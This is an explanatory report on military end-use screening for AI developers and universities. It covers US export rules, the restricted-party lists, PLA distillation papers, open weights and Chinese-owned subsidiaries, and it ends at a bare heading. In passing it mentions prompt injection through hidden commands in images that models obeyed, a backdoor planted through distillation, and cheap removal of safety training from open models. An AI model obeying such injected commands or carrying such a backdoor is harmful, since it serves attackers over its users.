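# How AI labs and universities could screen collaborators and customers for military end use

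## What military end-use screening is, and the lists and laws behind it

Military end-use screening is how a seller, laboratory or university checks whether its technology will go into weapons or other military systems, or to an organisation that works for a foreign armed force. Exporters of machine tools, aircraft parts and computer chips have long had to do it. AI developers and universities began later, with technology that governments now treat as militarily useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, said in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a hostile state could use advanced models to improve conventional weapons, develop weapons of mass destruction, and carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation.

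Military end-use screening applies to ordinary requests. For example, a company registered in Singapore might ask an American AI developer for API access to a model, which lets the company's software send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's servers. Or a laboratory abroad might propose a joint paper to a university group and offer to send a doctoral student for a year. The developer and the university have to decide what to check before they agree.

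What screening involves depends partly on how AI can reach a foreign defence programme, and most of the routes look ordinary. Co-authors and visiting staff take home methods, code and know-how. A defence group can buy through a subsidiary in a third country, or through a reseller, a business that passes other people's requests to a model through its own accounts, with or without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download. Sometimes a defence ministry openly signs a contract as the customer.

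### Five checks

A screener can ask five things about any of these dealings. They run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

1. Identity: who is the party? The evidence is a company's registration, address, directors and payment details, or a researcher's institution and publication record. The screener also compares the names with restricted-party lists, on which governments name organisations and limit some or all dealings with them.
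2. Ownership: who owns and controls it, up to the ultimate parent? Share registers, annual reports and declarations of beneficial ownership help here.
3. Military affiliation: does it serve an armed force? Procurement notices, defence contracts, joint laboratories and the funding acknowledgements in published papers all bear on this.
4. Purpose: what is this particular purchase or project for? The screener has the customer's own statement or the research proposal, and can ask whether the data, staff and hardware fit it.
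5. Conduct after access: does the use match what the party said? A developer has logs of requests, volumes and log-in locations. A university has the papers that its partner goes on to publish.

Banks and cloud companies use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish a customer's identity, ownership and purpose, before and during the service. Military affiliation is an additional question that an ordinary KYC form may not include.

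Affiliation is easier to establish than purpose. An organisation's ties to an army predate its application and leave records that outsiders can check. A provider has to take a customer's purpose largely on trust, and that purpose can change a month after the contract starts. BIS drafted its November 2026 rule accordingly. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that will supply large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies, identified by where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters. BIS made one exception based on purpose, for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos.

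General-purpose AI makes end use even harder to judge, because it has no equivalent of a turbine blade's specification, which narrows down the engines the blade could fit. An airline and an air force could send a language model nearly identical requests to summarise maintenance reports. Software that detects vehicles in overhead images is useful to both a traffic department and a military targeting cell. Many customers also build products for their own customers, so the developer sees only how its direct customers use the model. A screener who relies on affiliation instead will wrongly refuse some customers, such as a military hospital that wants help with payroll, and wrongly accept others, such as a civilian contractor with no military record yet.

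### The military end-use rules in US export law

For some exports, US law requires the exporter to ask who the end user is and what the end use will be. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that an item is meant, even in part, for a military end use or a military end user in one of seven countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to investigate. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement covers only items on a fixed list. For Russia and Belarus, it covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS reviews licence applications for the first group under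 a presumption of denial and for the second under a policy of denial, except for food and medicine.

The definitions are broad. Military end use means building an item into arms on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of weapons and military equipment, or into goods in certain military categories of Commerce's own control list. It also covers any item that "supports or contributes to" operating, maintaining, repairing, developing or producing such arms. A military end user is a country's armed services, national guard, national police or government intelligence organisations, or anyone else whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. Under that last clause, a private supplier becomes a military end user through what it does, so screeners can't fully separate the question of end user from that of end use, and someone has to decide how much defence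 work is enough.

The Singapore request exposes a gap in the rules. BIS keeps a Military End-User List but warns that it is not exhaustive, so exporters must judge for themselves whether an unlisted customer in China is a military end user. Outside China, a Chinese military end user counts as one only if BIS has named it. An unlisted Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese defence group is therefore not a military end user under section 744.21. The exporter still needs a licence if it knows that a scheduled item is headed for a military end use in China. The licence requirement then depends on the item's intended use, which is harder to establish than the customer's identity.

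Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers fewer users but more items. An exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR if it knows that the item is for a military-intelligence end user, meaning an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or several other states. BIS names examples, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, running or maintaining arms in support of such an organisation. BIS can also notify a single company in writing that specific exports need a licence because the risk of diversion is too high. Commerce invoked this power in June 2026 over access to two Anthropic models.

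### Lists that do different things

Screening software usually searches the US lists together, but the lists differ in legal effect and in whether they cover companies they do not name. The table draws on the regulations and two law-firm briefings, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) and Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*.

| List | Keeper | Effect of listing | Unnamed subsidiaries |
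|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence for the controlled items that each entry specifies | Outside the list at present |
| Military End-User List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence for the items scheduled under section 744.21 | Outside the list at present |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon may not contract with the company; others may still sell to it | The contract ban extends to companies it controls |
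| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | US persons may not deal with the party at all, in general, and must freeze its assets | Covered if listed parties own 50% or more |

The entries in the ownership column depend on a pending decision. In 2025 Commerce adopted a majority-ownership rule like the Treasury's, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

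Each list also rests on a different finding. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. Its test is whether an entity is acting, or at significant risk of acting, contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (heading of section 744.11, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a site carrying US trade regulations). Such conduct can have little to do with an army. The Treasury sanctions office's SDN list includes terrorists and drug traffickers as well as arms suppliers. Only the Pentagon's list, named after a section of a 2021 defence act, aims to identify "Chinese military companies", and it covers only those that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

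Because of that last condition, a company's absence from the list does not show that it has no ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon's update of 8 June 2026 added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, and brought the total to 188, by the count in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). It also removed ten. WilmerHale explain that the Pentagon had found that the ten do not operate in the United States, a finding that does not address their ties to the Chinese military.

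A Section 1260H listing does not ban sales to the listed company. The list began as a way to name and shame companies. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending procurement contracts with them, and from 30 June 2027 the ban will extend to many goods and services they produce. Cleary Gottlieb expects the first ban to have little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies listed (*Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms*, 2026). An AI developer that sells API access to Alibaba breaks no Section 1260H rule. It may still have good reasons to refuse, but it should know that refusing is its own policy. Ownership tests also differ between lists. A company that applies the Treasury's 50% threshold to the Entity List will turn away customers the law currently lets it serve, and one that ignores the threshold for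 the SDN list may break sanctions law.

China's military-civil fusion policy makes affiliation harder to judge. The policy aims to move technology, expertise and investment between the civilian economy and the defence sector. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* quotes a Pentagon announcement that describes it as a means for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to acquire technology from "companies, universities, and research programs that appear to be civilian entities". A civilian affiliation is therefore weak evidence that a collaborator has no military ties. A listing may also be weak evidence about a particular project, because Congress included contributors to military-civil fusion in the definition of a Chinese military company. The June 2026 list includes the Chinese Academy of Ordnance Science, the car makers BYD and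 NIO, and two makers of solar panels. China's foreign ministry complains that Washington overstretches the idea of national security. With a category this wide, a screener cannot tell from a listing which team inside a large company works on weapons, and needs to know who funds the team, whom it publishes with, and what it has built before.

### Visiting researchers and joint papers

The university's request falls under a different part of the EAR. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not count. Technology can be released through a conversation, or by letting someone look at equipment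 in a way that reveals how it works. So letting a visiting foreign student read controlled chip-design files in a California laboratory is an export, even if the files never leave the building.

Companies in older industries manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and on what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI developers should adopt such plans for their foreign staff, with deeper vetting for more sensitive access. It says employers should consider travel, continuing contacts and financial ties, and should not decide on nationality alone. It also recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information on demand and a record of opened files would miss it.

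These rules mostly don't apply to joint papers. BIS excludes from the EAR any technology or software that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A manuscript sent to a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it already counts as published. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft for patentable ideas or for its own confidential data.

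The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so controlled software or technology that one side hands over to do the work stays controlled. It also lapses if the researchers decide to keep results back, so a university that adds a confidentiality clause because it worries about its partner may bring the project under export control. If both sides intend to publish, the exclusion applies whoever the co-author works for, even a missile institute. A university that wants to know about military affiliation therefore has to ask on its own initiative.

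### API access, open weights and distillation

A customer who uses a model through an API receives its answers but not the model itself. The developer can see the requests and close the account, so it is well placed to make all five checks. It is less clear whether the law requires them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces a line of BIS opinions from 2009 onwards under which remote use of software on a US server is not an export, so long as the user cannot download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, section 744.21 does not apply when a developer sells API access, even to a weapons maker. Commerce took the opposite view in its June 2026 action against Anthropic's models, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)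 calls novel. The November rule on data centres narrows the old position for the supply of computing power above a set threshold, but does not settle whether a call to a model is an export.

Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, published for anyone to download. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and adapt it with their own data without telling anyone. The developer can't identify users or read their logs, so a single decision before release, about what the model could do in military hands, has to replace every other check. A licence that forbids military use helps only if the developer learns of a breach. Export law does not fill this gap, because BIS does not regulate unclassified technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule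 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but Commerce never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control category for model weights.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller sends many prompts through an API, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The result is a weaker copy of some of the original's abilities, in weights that the distiller owns and can use for anything. Identity and purpose checks are poor protection because the distiller can pose as an ordinary business with a heavy workload or spread the work across many accounts. Better evidence comes from the prompts, which may follow a template, cover a subject systematically, or ask for worked reasoning at a volume no ordinary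 product would need. The developer has to notice this while the collection is under way, because the distiller keeps the answers even if its account is later closed.

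## US models in Chinese military research papers

Some Chinese researchers, including members of the PLA, have described their work with American models in Chinese journals. Their papers are the best public evidence that commercial AI reaches a foreign military, because a company that distils an American model against its owner's terms has good reason to keep quiet about it. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) surveys these papers. It was published on 30 July by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that follows China's armed forces. Reuters built on that survey with its own review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published on 31 July 2026.

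### What the two reviews counted

Sunny Cheung reviewed "dozens" of openly accessible academic and industry papers published between 2024 and 2026, looking for attempts to copy the reasoning of Western models and hide the copying, for authors with ties to the PLA or the defence industry, and for uses in surveillance, policing or cyber operations. The study does not explain how the papers were found or selected, so it can show that such work exists but not how common it is. The Reuters figure also can't show how common such work is, because it counts only the documents that Reuters reviewed. Some of those documents, on drones and target recognition, use distillation that may not involve an American model.

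Three of the papers in Cheung's main text use a named American model as a teacher, meaning that its outputs train a smaller model. Two of those three have authors in China's armed forces. Another paper tests American models for weaknesses. The rest deal with Chinese models, ways of attacking AI systems, or the law.

One of the two military papers comes from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary internal-security force. *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏* ("Knowledge distillation of large language models based on chain of thought", 2024), by Li, Pu and colleagues, describes training a small model to reason like a large one. The team had the large model write out its reasoning on sample questions, corrected some of the examples, and trained the small model on the results. Cheung reports that the large model was OpenAI's InstructGPT, that the team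 collected eight answers to each question, and that the small model improved greatly. Cheung adds that OpenAI forbids national-security uses without its approval and forbids using its outputs to build competing models. But the policy pages cited for these rules date from October 2025 and later, well after the paper appeared, so they do not show that the team broke the terms in force at the time. Cheung also does not report how the team got access to InstructGPT, so outsiders cannot tell which of the five checks OpenAI made.

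### Unit 96941 and GPT-3.5

The other military paper, *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is better documented. It lists its authors' affiliation as PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its subject is writing one-sentence descriptions of what pieces of code do, so that programmers need not read the code itself. ChatGPT does this well, but using it means sending the code to an untrusted third party, which many organisations will not accept. So the unit trained an open-source model with 350 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on sample outputs from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Cheung quotes its finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

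Nearly all of this had appeared two years earlier in a paper from the University of Notre Dame, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. For *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) used the same one-line prompt to have GPT-3.5 describe each of about 2.15 million Java methods (short blocks of code) in a sentence. The methods came from open-source projects, and the prompts were sent in June 2023. They then trained a 350-million-parameter model on the answers, which took about ten and a half hours on a workstation graphics card. Fifteen programmers each rated both models' summaries of 30 methods. Su and McMillan found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision, though the raters slightly preferred GPT-3.5's summaries, by 52% to 46%.

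The PLA abstract opens with the same definition as the Notre Dame paper, in almost the same words, then raises the same worry about untrusted third parties and proposes the same remedy, with a model of the same size. The unit most likely followed the Notre Dame paper closely, and it may have reused its data. Su and McMillan publicly released the GPT-3.5 summaries, the trained models and the code, so if the unit started from those files, it never needed an OpenAI account. This is an inference from the similarity between the papers, and the unit could equally have collected new summaries using the same method.

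If the unit queried GPT-3.5 itself, someone sold it access without identifying the military affiliation printed on its paper. Monitoring its usage might still have caught it, since two million requests built on one template look nothing like a programmer's normal use. But the Notre Dame collection would have looked the same to OpenAI, and a customer check would have correctly cleared it as an American university doing public research. If the unit instead downloaded the published dataset, there was no sale to screen, and export law would not have prevented the download because it exempts published research.

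In either case, the PLA made only a modest gain, a way to document software without showing it to a foreign company. Su and McMillan caution, citing earlier work, that a small model trained this way copies the large one only on the narrow task used in training.

Cheung suggests that these programmers' unit may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, because Rocket Force unit numbers begin with 96. Reuters describes what seems to be the same unit as working on intelligence and cyber operations. Both could be right, since a missile force needs such specialists too. Any part of the PLA is a military end user, so a screener can make most decisions without settling the question. The unit's role would matter under section 744.22, where the stricter rule on military intelligence applies to every item subject to US export regulations.

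### A text classifier trained on Claude

Researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the ordnance industry, distilled Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku into a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories. Haiku was the smallest of the Claude 3 models released in March 2024. According to Cheung, the researchers proposed using the classifier for "social media monitoring and content moderation systems".

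This is evidence that a Chinese institution with a military past learned from an American model, but it is weak evidence of military end use. Social media companies everywhere need such classifiers, and where the aim is political control, the likely users are censors and police. A provider that asked only who the customer was and what the classifier was for would have found a civilian university and a common commercial purpose. The ordnance connection would come up only if the provider also asked about military affiliation. The university's origins would then justify a closer look at its current defence contracts, though Cheung does not mention any.

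The claim is also hard to trace because Cheung's footnote cites the wrong paper, one by Jiang Biyi and colleagues on prompt injection (hijacking a model with hidden instructions) in military command systems. A paper by Yin Zhaoyu and colleagues, cited three notes earlier, is a better match. It covers classifying text with little training data and limited hardware, but Cheung cites it for a claim about removing watermarks, the statistical marks that can show which model produced a text. Cheung cites a paper on watermark attacks for a claim that researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude obeyed them. The three references seem to have been swapped. Each fits one of the other two claims, so readers can match them by title.

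Some of Cheung's other citations only loosely support the claims they accompany. Cheung cites one paper, from the University of Science and Technology of China, as an example of researchers deliberately concealing a model's origins. Its title and Cheung's own description suggest it is about planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in a model that many participants train together without pooling their data. Distillation there helps the saboteur's contribution look normal to the defences. Cheung also claims that an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence conglomerate, "has used" distillation to build tools for intelligence collection and malware detection, but cites a survey of other people's work. Finally, Cheung interprets an Air Force Engineering University paper on "black-box attacks" as preparation for copying closed models. In machine learning, the phrase usually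 means fooling a model whose inner workings the attacker can't see, and attackers often practise on a distilled stand-in.

None of these problems affects the Unit 96941 paper, whose abstract and affiliation match Cheung's account.

### Drones, cameras and target recognition

The papers on drones and target recognition have the most obvious military use but the weakest connection to American companies. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is older than chatbots, and Su and McMillan give image classification as its classic application. A drone has little power and may lose its radio link, so its designers want a recognition model small enough to run on board. They can train the larger model on their own images or use a Chinese one.

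Civilian security research also uses distillation. Engineers at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group distilled large security models to run on the processors inside street cameras, which pick out faces in crowds under poor light. Cheung notes that most of the distillation research on public security appears to start from Chinese models. A university screening a prospective partner's publications should therefore check which teacher model was used before treating "distillation" as a sign of copied American technology. A partner who builds target recognition for weapons is still a concern, whichever teacher model they used.

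### Old models and late papers

All the American models in these papers are old. InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 date from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o from 2024. Cheung attributes this to the one to two years Chinese journals take to review and publish papers, and concludes that the papers show the minimum of current Chinese capability. The delay explains why no 2026 model appears, but it doesn't show that PLA units are using one. Journals may distort the picture in both directions, since they leave out secret work, while researchers may exaggerate the military relevance of harmless projects to win funding.

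A paper does not show that a system has been fielded. The Unit 96941 abstract describes an experiment on code summaries and reports no deployment, and the North University classifier was only proposed for use in monitoring. But papers are dated and name their authors, so screeners can use them as evidence of who worked with whom and on what.

In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a later Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). The Notre Dame paper supports that description of the technique. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, also distinguished legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and more efficient models, from covert copying on an industrial scale, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that month. Neither government's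 position addresses the PLA unit's project, which was small and technically ordinary but is a concern because the PLA employed the people who carried it out.

Some Chinese scholars go further than the officials. Cheung cites Han Shuo of Xiangtan University, who argues that American companies can hardly enforce their bans on distillation, because copyright protects how something is expressed and distillation copies what a model does. Han proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even without the owner's consent. An American company that relied on its terms of service to keep out military users would have little hope of enforcing them in a Chinese court that shared Han's view.

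### ChatBIT and Llama's ban on military use

The papers tie American technology to military purposes much more firmly when the models are open-weight. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model intended to answer questions about military intelligence without the fabrications that general chatbots produce. The researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune, or train further, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others came from Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

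The researchers tested ChatBIT against a weak baseline, Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the Reuters story that made ChatBIT widely known that November, reported that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure seems to come from an early estimate of Vicuna's ability as a general chatbot, so it is little evidence of ChatBIT's military knowledge. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put the model into service, but they hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

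Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair because ChatBIT was fine-tuned, which takes far less data than training from scratch. Meta had already paid to give the base model its general abilities, so the researchers only had to add a speciality.

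Chinese arms makers have tried uses closer to combat. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a simulation by engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a maker of land weapons under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to make decisions for simulated troops in training exercises. These are also papers and simulations, but they involve an American model, a defence employer and a military purpose, and very little of the API evidence shows all three together.

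Meta's terms prohibited all of these uses, ruling out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and weapons development. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's policy. Meta also said that it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang noted that the company had few ways to enforce its terms on a public model. In the earlier study, Cheung called such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta did not object to military use in general, and later in November 2024 it opened Llama to US government agencies and defence contractors. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, discussed that decision alongside the PLA's use of open models.

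Meta could not have screened the ChatBIT team, because the team was never its customer in the ordinary sense. Some publishers of open weights ask for a name and an institution before a download, but even an honest recipient can copy the files to another site, where people can download them without filling in the form. Checks on ownership and affiliation fail for the same reason. An applicant can also truthfully give "language research" as the purpose and change the subject a year later. Publishers cannot see how people use a model after downloading it. Outsiders learned what the Academy's researchers had done because the researchers published it, more than a year after Meta released the model.

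Training an open model to refuse military requests does not solve the problem of military use, because users can remove the safeguards. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted that doing this to a leading open model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees were concerned about American companies using Chinese models, but the method works just as well on American weights in a Chinese laboratory. The remaining control is the developer's decision whether to release the weights, and withholding them from the PLA also means withholding them from hospitals and students.

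### If the PLA can use a Chinese model instead

Even if every American developer turned away every customer with ties to the PLA, a Chinese military programmer could still download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on the PLA's own network. If that model is nearly as good, the refusals would cost American companies some revenue and deny the PLA very little. Military users may even prefer the local model, as Unit 96941 did, because their code and questions stay on that network.

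The evidence for this substitution argument grew during 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes as free to download and a rival to the best American models. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete software exploits without human help. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

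A gap still remains, and it varies by model and task. Axios reported that British and American government testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 in July and found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The Zhipu result, the strongest evidence for substitution, puts the Chinese model level with an American one from the spring, but American companies had newer models by September. Screening access to those newer models still denies a military customer some capability for a few months at a time.

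The Chinese substitutes may also depend on American models. The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that Alibaba's Qwen-Max would identify itself as Claude and that DeepSeek-V3 would name OpenAI as its creator. This is evidence of extraction but not proof, since the web is full of text written by American chatbots and a model can pick up the names from there. If the committees are right, screening not only keeps current American models from military customers but also slows the development of open models that the PLA could use instead.

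People disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Cheung, who has collected more evidence of military distillation than most, writes that distillation's role in China's AI industry is "not decisive". If distillation is only one factor, better screening would delay the Chinese substitutes without preventing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open models because he thinks it would be ineffective, and worries more about chip exports to China, distillation of American models and the lack of strong safety testing. An API supplies computing power as well as the model, so a customer who falls back on a large open model has to find the chips to run it.

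The value of refusing a military customer therefore depends on the task. Refusal achieves nothing for one-sentence summaries of Java code, because Notre Dame's public model could write them in 2023. For finding and exploiting software flaws, a five-month lead is worth protecting, since defenders can use the better model to repair their systems before attackers have an equally good one. Refusal can also make military use harder to detect. The developer of an American API can read a military group's requests and close its account, but cannot see what the group does with a downloaded model until the group publishes.

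## Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore and the majority-ownership rule

Companies that the Pentagon links to China's military can also buy American AI openly through a subsidiary in another country. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Section 1260H list. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* and Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* summarise the investigation, and neither mentions military use of the models by the subsidiaries.

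The sellers knew who their customers were and who owned them, since they could tell the newspaper whom they were supplying. OpenAI also monitored how its customers behaved. Neither summary mentions a check on military affiliation or purpose. It is still disputed whether having a Chinese parent company should have been enough to refuse the sale.

### Why the sales were legal

None of the usual rules applied, because a Section 1260H listing does not ban sales, no military end use was known, and BIS's older opinions do not treat API access as an export. By the summer of 2026 the US government had restricted access to a few frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but it had not banned Chinese-headquartered companies from using other advanced models.

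A Chinese company's Singapore unit can sign contracts that its parent in Hangzhou or Shenzhen cannot. The Next Web attributes this to the law, which it says restricts mainland China and not Singapore. But the 1260H list does not stop either Alibaba's head office or its Singapore office from buying API access. The main obstacle in Hangzhou is OpenAI's decision not to serve mainland China, which OpenAI could extend to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere without waiting for Congress.

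Alibaba also disputes the listing, and sued the Pentagon in federal court in San Jose on 23 June 2026, about two weeks after it was listed. It called the decision "arbitrary and capricious", according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*. It says it is not a military company and has no part in China's military-civil fusion strategy. So far it has won relief only from a lobbying restriction. A law that took effect at the end of June bars the Pentagon from working with companies whose lobbyists also represent listed companies, and Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company. A judge ordered a temporary reprieve in July, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). On 26 October the court granted a preliminary injunction that lets Alibaba keep lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors. Alibaba stays on the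 list while the main case continues.

Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that two other Chinese companies have got further in challenging their listings. In August a federal court blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. The same month an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI. It saw merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified records did not show a contribution to China's defence industry. The classified records may show more. Still, if an AI developer refuses customers only because their parent companies are on the Pentagon's list, a court order could remove that reason overnight, with no change in what the parents do. A listing is a better reason to check whether the parent has defence contracts than to refuse the customer outright.

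### What the three developers ask

Anthropic refuses these customers because of who owns them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended its regional ban to organisations controlled through ownership from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also said that their subsidiaries could distil Claude, use it to compete with American and allied technology companies, or use it to build applications that end up serving the military.

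OpenAI does not serve mainland China directly. Elsewhere, it accepts some Chinese-owned customers if it can apply its safeguards there and monitor what they do. The Next Web reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it did not think "nationality alone should decide access". Its published rules fit that position. *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* covers where the user is and where the payment method comes from, and does not mention owners. An American customer on a trip to Shanghai may therefore have trouble logging in, while an Alibaba subsidiary with an office and a bank account in Singapore would not.

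Google also relies on location and on usage policies that forbid distillation. It offers its AI tools in both Singapore and Hong Kong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so Google's geographic limits differ from the Commerce Department's. Google told the Financial Times that geographical restrictions alone cannot stop distillation, because sophisticated users can get around them.

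OpenAI's approach had its first public test in June 2026, the month before the story appeared. OpenAI detected suspected distillation by users linked to Alibaba, suspended their API access and reported them to the US government. That month, Anthropic blamed Alibaba for a far larger campaign through fake accounts. It is unclear whether OpenAI's suspension covered the Singapore subsidiary that the newspaper asked about. The episode supports OpenAI's claim that it can monitor these customers and act, though it acted only after the suspected copying had begun.

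### Enforcing the ownership rule

Anthropic's stricter rule did not stop Chinese companies from using Claude. The Financial Times found that Ant Financial, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had given its employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud. All of this broke Anthropic's terms, although Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, published on 3 July 2026, notes that it reportedly did not break American or Chinese law.

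The Ant accounts are the most telling, because Anthropic wrote the rule ten months earlier for this kind of customer, a Singapore entity of a Chinese company. Either nobody traced the owner when the accounts opened, or somebody did and the accounts stayed open. The ByteDance engineers are harder to screen, because an ownership check on a personal account finds only a private individual with a card, and the sign-up doesn't record the employer.

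Anthropic's response in early July relied mostly on signs of users' locations. It looked at the time zones on their computers and pursued services that relay requests from China through overseas accounts. It also reportedly asked for government identity documents from accounts it had flagged as suspicious. Those measures would catch an engineer in Beijing using a Singapore account but would do little about Ant staff who work in Singapore. To screen them, Anthropic still has to find out who owns their employer.

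Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their policies again in the autumn. On 8 October, Anthropic announced an update, in force from 12 November, that clarifies which people and businesses its regional limits cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI published a change that requires services to get its approval from 20 November if they give other people direct access to its models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains. A company does not need approval just to build a model into its own app. Under the OpenAI rule, an Alibaba subsidiary that used GPT for a shopping assistant would not need approval, but an American company that ran a gateway to many models would.

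### The arithmetic of 50%

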